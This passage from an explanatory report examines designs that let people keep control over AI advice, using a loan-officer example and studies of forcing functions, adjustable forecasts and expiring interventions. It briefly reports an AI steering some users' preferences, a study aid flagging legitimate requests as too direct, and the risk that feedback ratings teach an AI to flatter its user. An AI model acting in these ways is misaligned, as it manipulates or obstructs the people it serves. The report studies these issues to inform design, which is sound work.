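*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. One limit applies to the total difference between the person's expected preferences under the system and under a reference policy, and another to the change in a single step. In the example, Dana's rating of B rises by 4 points. With a total limit of 2, the AI would have to stop showing verdicts before she came to prefer them.

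This limit prevents large changes without requiring anyone to judge which ones are good, so it would also prevent good ones. It would stop her from learning to value the page of arguments. If the bank counted beliefs along with preferences, as Carroll and colleagues do, the limit would also restrict an accurate AI that was improving her judgement.

The baseline is also hard to observe, because nobody can see what Dana would have preferred had she never used the AI. The bank can randomly give some officers verdicts and others pages of arguments, and compare what each group comes to prefer. But this measures the average shift, which could miss steering that affects few officers, and Williams and colleagues' model steered only 2 per cent of its users. To find officers who were steered, the bank would have to look at how each officer's preferences changed and read the advice that officer had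 received.

### Asking the user

Dana could also decide for herself whether she wants to change. A change she knows about and endorses on reflection comes closer to the authenticity that autonomy requires. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of survey respondents opposed AI that argues for a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. This doesn't mean the other 82 per cent agreed to be influenced. Telling an AI to stay neutral would not be enough, because neither of Dana's formats argues for a view of lending.

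It is hard to decide when to ask Dana about the verdicts. In December she will probably say that she likes them, because the AI has shifted her preferences in their favour. In January she can't yet know what she would come to value. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some anyway. It isn't obvious that the AI should follow her earlier request. Their mathematics also has no direct way to express a preference about being influenced, and they suggest adding one.

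Dana would also need facts, because the people in the dot experiment misjudged which program had influenced them. In January the bank could tell her that officers who receive verdicts usually come to prefer them, and how many planted errors those officers miss. In December it could show her her own figures, return her to the page of arguments for a month, and then ask which format she wants. If she still chose the verdicts, that would be better evidence than a rating of 9 that the preference was her own.

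## Which designs help users keep control, and at what cost?

If the bank shows Dana her own figures before she chooses a format, she gets some say in how her AI treats her. But she would make that choice only once or twice a year, and she decides on loans every day. Researchers have proposed several ways to give people control during daily work, and have tested some of them. Some take more time or reduce accuracy, and at least one makes people feel in control without giving them much power over the result.

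### Adjusting the AI's answer

People often refuse to use a statistical model once they know it makes mistakes, even when their own are bigger. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept such a model if they could change its answers.

In their first study, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students in a mathematics test. They saw nine facts about each student and knew that a model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Better predictions earned more money. In the group that had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent chose the model. In the group that could move each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it. The second group also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model.

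The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a second study with 816 people, 47 per cent accepted a model they couldn't change. When changes of up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles were allowed, the figures were 71, 71 and 68 per cent. With the 2-percentile limit, those who chose the model changed its predictions by only 1.3 percentiles on average.

The option to adjust the model's predictions slightly gives people mostly a feeling of control. People who couldn't adjust the predictions were free to ignore them and make their own, as two-thirds did in the first study. The option to adjust persuaded many people to give up that freedom for limited influence over the model's predictions. People in that study who hadn't seen the model's predictions differed from them by 18.7 percentiles on average, so a limit of 2 percentiles allows an adjustment of only about a tenth of that difference.

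A tight limit on how far people can adjust a model's forecasts can be useful, since their adjustments often make the forecasts worse. But it also stops them from using information the model doesn't have. Suppose Dana's AI puts a café's chance of default at 10 per cent, but she learns by phone that the landlord is ending the lease and now thinks the chance is 50 per cent. If she may move the estimate by only 2 points, the most she can enter is 12 per cent, and the bank will probably make the loan.

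Another group in the first study could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students, by any amount, and 73 per cent of them chose the model. That limit would have suited Dana better, because she could enter 50 for the café and leave ordinary files alone. She would have to choose which files to override, but a bank can apparently get its officers to use an AI without restricting them to tiny changes.

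In a third study, letting people modify the model made them more satisfied with the process, more likely to believe that the model was better than they were, and more likely to choose a model for later predictions. In a system that lasts for years, a little control at the start could therefore lead people to hand over more of the decision later.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Dietvorst and colleagues also let one group see the model's predictions first and change them as much as they liked. This group's predictions differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who hadn't seen the model's. So being free to change a model's prediction without limit doesn't stop people from being drawn towards it.

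*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think. Doctors already use similar devices, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In the experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

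One forcing design made people answer first and let them revise after seeing the AI's advice. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown its advice straight away agreed with it 64 per cent of the time. The three forcing designs reduced this to 48 per cent. They didn't differ detectably from one another, so a short wait may work about as well as making people answer before they see the advice.

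But the overall score hardly changed. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures for correct advice are estimates based on the other two columns and the share of questions with wrong advice (3 of every 12).

| | Advice wrong | Advice right (estimated) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (same questions) | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
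| Forcing designs | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Forcing raised scores by 19 points where the advice was wrong and lowered them by about 5 where it was right. Right advice was three times as common, so the loss cancelled most of the gain. When the advice was wrong, people with forcing still did much worse than people who had no AI.

Whether forcing improves decisions overall therefore depends on how accurate the AI is. If people responded in the same way to a more accurate AI, the gain and the loss from forcing would cancel out when the AI was right about 79 per cent of the time. With an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time, forcing would lower the score from about 66 to 63 per cent. The 79 per cent figure is uncertain because it depends on a small estimated loss. Still, by December Dana's AI is right on 86 per cent of files, so forcing might give her more control but lead to slightly more bad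 decisions for the bank.

Forcing has a reputation for annoying people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, describes the most effective designs as often frustrating or cumbersome. Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between effectiveness and acceptance, but their ratings support it only weakly. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). They also gave them lower ratings for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but these two differences could easily be chance. People who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, but this correlation doesn't show that forcing caused dislike.

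Forcing may also help some users more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding thinking improved from 2 to 11 per cent on the full task, which required choosing both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. Other people improved from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance. But both groups gained about equally in picking the ingredient to remove.

How much time a 30-second wait adds depends on the work. It would add ten minutes to Dana's week of twenty loans. For a programmer who approves a hundred of an agent's actions in one afternoon, it would add 50 minutes, and the programmer would probably turn the feature off.

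### Showing advice only when the person is unsure

A system could save time by interrupting or advising people only in selected cases. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal of this kind by the medical AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School. In his team's randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the AI did better than 78 per cent of them on a standard measure of accuracy. Yet its help did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, because they gave its answers too little weight. The combination worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high. When the AI's confidence was low, its advice made results worse.

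Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. Limiting the advice this way protects clinicians' judgement on the cases they read. But they lose control over the cases the AI reads alone, because they can't overrule it on cases they never see.

A hospital could adopt only the part about advice, but it would then miss cases in which a clinician is confident and wrong. Penda's advice button had the same weakness. The hospital could reduce this risk by also showing the advice whenever the AI and the clinician are both confident but disagree, though the clinician would have to record her own answer first. The radiologist study supports the idea that confidence matters, but it did not test this arrangement.

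### Advice during or after the clinician's own reading

The clinical evidence seems to contradict the argument for having users make their own judgement before they see the AI's output. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* reproduces the abstract of an analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, which found that clinicians benefited more from AI when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

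The two findings are compatible if the AI in most of these studies was usually right. Clinicians who see its output while they read would then accept more good advice, which could outweigh the extra mistakes they accept. Clinicians who have already committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to change it. The timing result is about performance, so it doesn't show that clinicians who read with the AI are better at noticing when it is wrong. Studies with different timing may also differ in their tasks, AI and clinicians, so it is hard to be sure that timing caused the difference.

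Recording people's initial judgements shows who switched after seeing advice and whether switching helped, as in the studies of appropriate reliance. An accuracy score doesn't capture this. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical datasets in which clinicians judged each case before they saw any advice. Three of the datasets come from a study of 274 medical professionals who assessed endoscopy results with a simulated AI.

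A hospital that chooses simultaneous reading for its accuracy therefore loses much of its evidence about who is deciding. It could recover some by asking clinicians for a judgement before they see the AI's on a random tenth of cases. Clinicians would go without the AI's immediate help only on those cases, and the hospital could track their unaided accuracy from month to month.

Junior clinicians gain more, but like the developers who handed their code to an AI, they may never learn to check its work. A hospital might reasonably give juniors simultaneous advice on urgent cases and, on routine ones, have them make their own judgment before seeing the advice.

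### Help on request or after a pause

Control over delegation also depends on how users decide when the AI takes over part of the work. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of deciding this. Its 66 participants solved sliding puzzles by moving cars out of the way so that a red car could leave the board. A third had no AI. Another third could press a button to ask the AI for a chosen number of moves. The rest set a timer before each puzzle, for example "make five moves if I do nothing for ten seconds". Both AI groups could stop the AI while it was moving the cars.

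Each puzzle started with a budget of $3, which fell by 1 cent a second and 5 cents for every move by the AI. Participants kept their average remaining budget as a bonus. All three groups made about the same progress. The AI always followed the shortest solution, so the groups that used it wasted fewer moves. But on puzzles where they used it, the AI made an average of 24 moves with the button, costing $1.21, and 21 with the timer, costing $1.05. The group without AI had more money left than the timer group. It also had more left than the button group, by a similar amount, but that difference could have been chance.

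The timer group rated the AI's helpfulness at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the button group. With 22 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. It became statistically significant only when Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. So the evidence that people prefer the timer is weak.

Participants' comments suggest that people want different arrangements. One person with a button wanted the AI to step in when they struggled, while one with a timer would have preferred a button. Among those who had no AI, 10 of the 12 who planned their moves systematically said they would want help on request, and 5 of the 9 who worked by trial and error would want help after failed attempts.

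A timer lets the user set her own rule for when to delegate. Dana could set her AI to stay silent until she has spent five minutes on a file without deciding. But participants in the experiment couldn't change the timer during a puzzle, and a rule Dana sets in the morning may not suit an unusual file in the afternoon. The AI made no mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether either arrangement helps people catch them.

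### Correcting what the AI learns

Dana could have both a button and a timer and still be unable to stop her AI from learning the wrong lesson from the flood. There is much less evidence on how users can control an AI's adaptation. Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, asked 18 graduate students what kind of control they would want. The students used ChatGPT for a writing or programming task, first without and then with ChatWise, a browser extension that comments on students' requests to ChatGPT and encourages them to think for themselves.

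ChatWise was meant to protect students' control over their own thinking, but it sometimes misclassified what they were doing and so decided for them which thinking mattered. One student had already solved a programming problem and wanted ChatGPT only to fix a small formatting error, but ChatWise still showed a red warning about asking for direct help. Another followed its advice to break a problem into smaller steps, and ChatWise then flagged the requests for those steps as too direct.

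Most students wanted the comments to adapt automatically to their knowledge and the task, but they also wanted to control how the comments adapted. In groups, they designed settings for their level of experience and for the detail and tone of comments, as well as a way to reply when the guidance didn't fit. One group added a comment history, and like and dislike buttons to influence later comments.

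These proposals would give users different amounts of control. Like and dislike buttons are easy to use, but they could teach the AI to please its user, as thumbs-up ratings can. A history shows what the AI said but not what it learned. Letting users correct the AI's interpretation comes closest to what Dana needed. Before the April update, her screen could have shown the lesson "shops should get a third less" and let her limit it to the weeks of the flood.

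Fan and colleagues didn't test whether any of these controls would work. Their participants had studied subjects such as AI and interface design, so they may want more settings than a busy loan officer would. If Dana had to check 30 lessons after each quarterly update, at two minutes each, she would need an hour. After the first ten, she might start approving them unread, as people do with an agent's permission requests.

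Letting an AI learn automatically from every correction avoids this work but can repeat the flood problem. Bhatt and Mayer (2026), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction*, propose letting people accept, reject or change an AI's suggestions at any time and having the AI treat their corrections as preferences. In one of their scenarios, a warehouse robot plans to stop at 1.5 metres, and its operator changes this to 1 metre. The robot obeys, and the system records the correction for future use. But the operator may have wanted the shorter distance only because of a pallet that will be gone tomorrow. Bhatt and Mayer have not tested their proposal with users, and they leave open how an AI should weigh learned preferences against a new situation.

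### Interventions that expire

Dana could also tell the AI from the start that a change is temporary. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should let users change an AI's behaviour for a limited time or a single case. The AI then returns to normal by itself, so the user doesn't have to remember to switch it back.

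His main example is a car that parks itself. The driver might pause it while a group of small children walks past, take over the steering to avoid the soil around a tree, or tell the car to turn earlier than usual this once. For decisions about individual cases, the options include:

- rejecting the AI's decision
- changing the decision
- changing the data or threshold behind it for this case
- trying out a different rule to see what would happen
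- changing the rule for certain types of future case

With such a system, Dana could have entered "a third less for shops until the road reopens". The AI would have applied the rule to the shops she meant and dropped it when the road reopened. The bank would still have had to mark those loans as exceptions before the next retraining, but it could have used the label to find them.

Herrmann also wants interventions to be rare. He argues that if users have to intervene repeatedly, the organisation should reconfigure or replace the AI. By that standard, the bank should have acted long before Dana corrected the same mistake for the fortieth time in June.

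He also suggests that people can learn from interventions. When an AI warns that a pump will fail, an operator with a spare pump ready might ignore the warning to see whether it was right. She might also raise the threshold for warnings and check whether the AI would still have caught earlier failures. To judge the new threshold, she also needs to know how many false alarms it would have prevented. The method suits pumps better than loans, because the operator soon sees whether a pump fails, while Dana's feedback on loans is late and incomplete.

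Herrmann bases his case on earlier literature and practical examples rather than an experiment comparing people with and without such controls. The examples show that the idea is coherent and that parts of it already exist, for instance in heating systems with a temporary party mode. Somebody still has to watch for trouble, and the examples don't show that people notice in time when they should intervene.

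### The designs compared

The experiments on adjustment, forcing and help with puzzles each lasted a single session, so their results may not hold after months of use. In the table, "strong" means several experiments agree, "moderate" means there is one good experiment or a broad but indirect comparison, and "weak" means the evidence is small, indirect or only an argument.

| Design | What it protects | Strength of evidence | Cost |
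|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes to the AI's answer | The single decision, but only slightly | Strong that people accept the AI more readily, weak that they gain control | Accuracy and satisfaction improved, but people can't make large corrections |
| Complete overrides in a limited number of cases | The single decision, until the overrides run out | Moderate for acceptance, weak for control | People have to ration their overrides |
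| Answering first, waiting, or asking before advice appears | The single decision | Moderate | Up to 30 seconds a case with the wait, less use of good advice, a system that feels more complex |
| Advice only when the person is unsure | The single decision | Weak | Confident mistakes go unnoticed |
| Advice during the person's own reading | None of the three, and it hides who decided | Moderate for better performance, none for control | No record of the person's own judgement |
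| Help on request or after a pause the user sets | Delegation | Weak | Money spent on help without more progress, no clear difference in satisfaction |
| Settings and corrections for what the AI learns | Adaptation | Weak | Time to check each lesson, with no measurements yet |
| Interventions that expire | The single decision and delegation, and adaptation if the bank also marks the training data | Weak | Constant attention, with no measurements yet |
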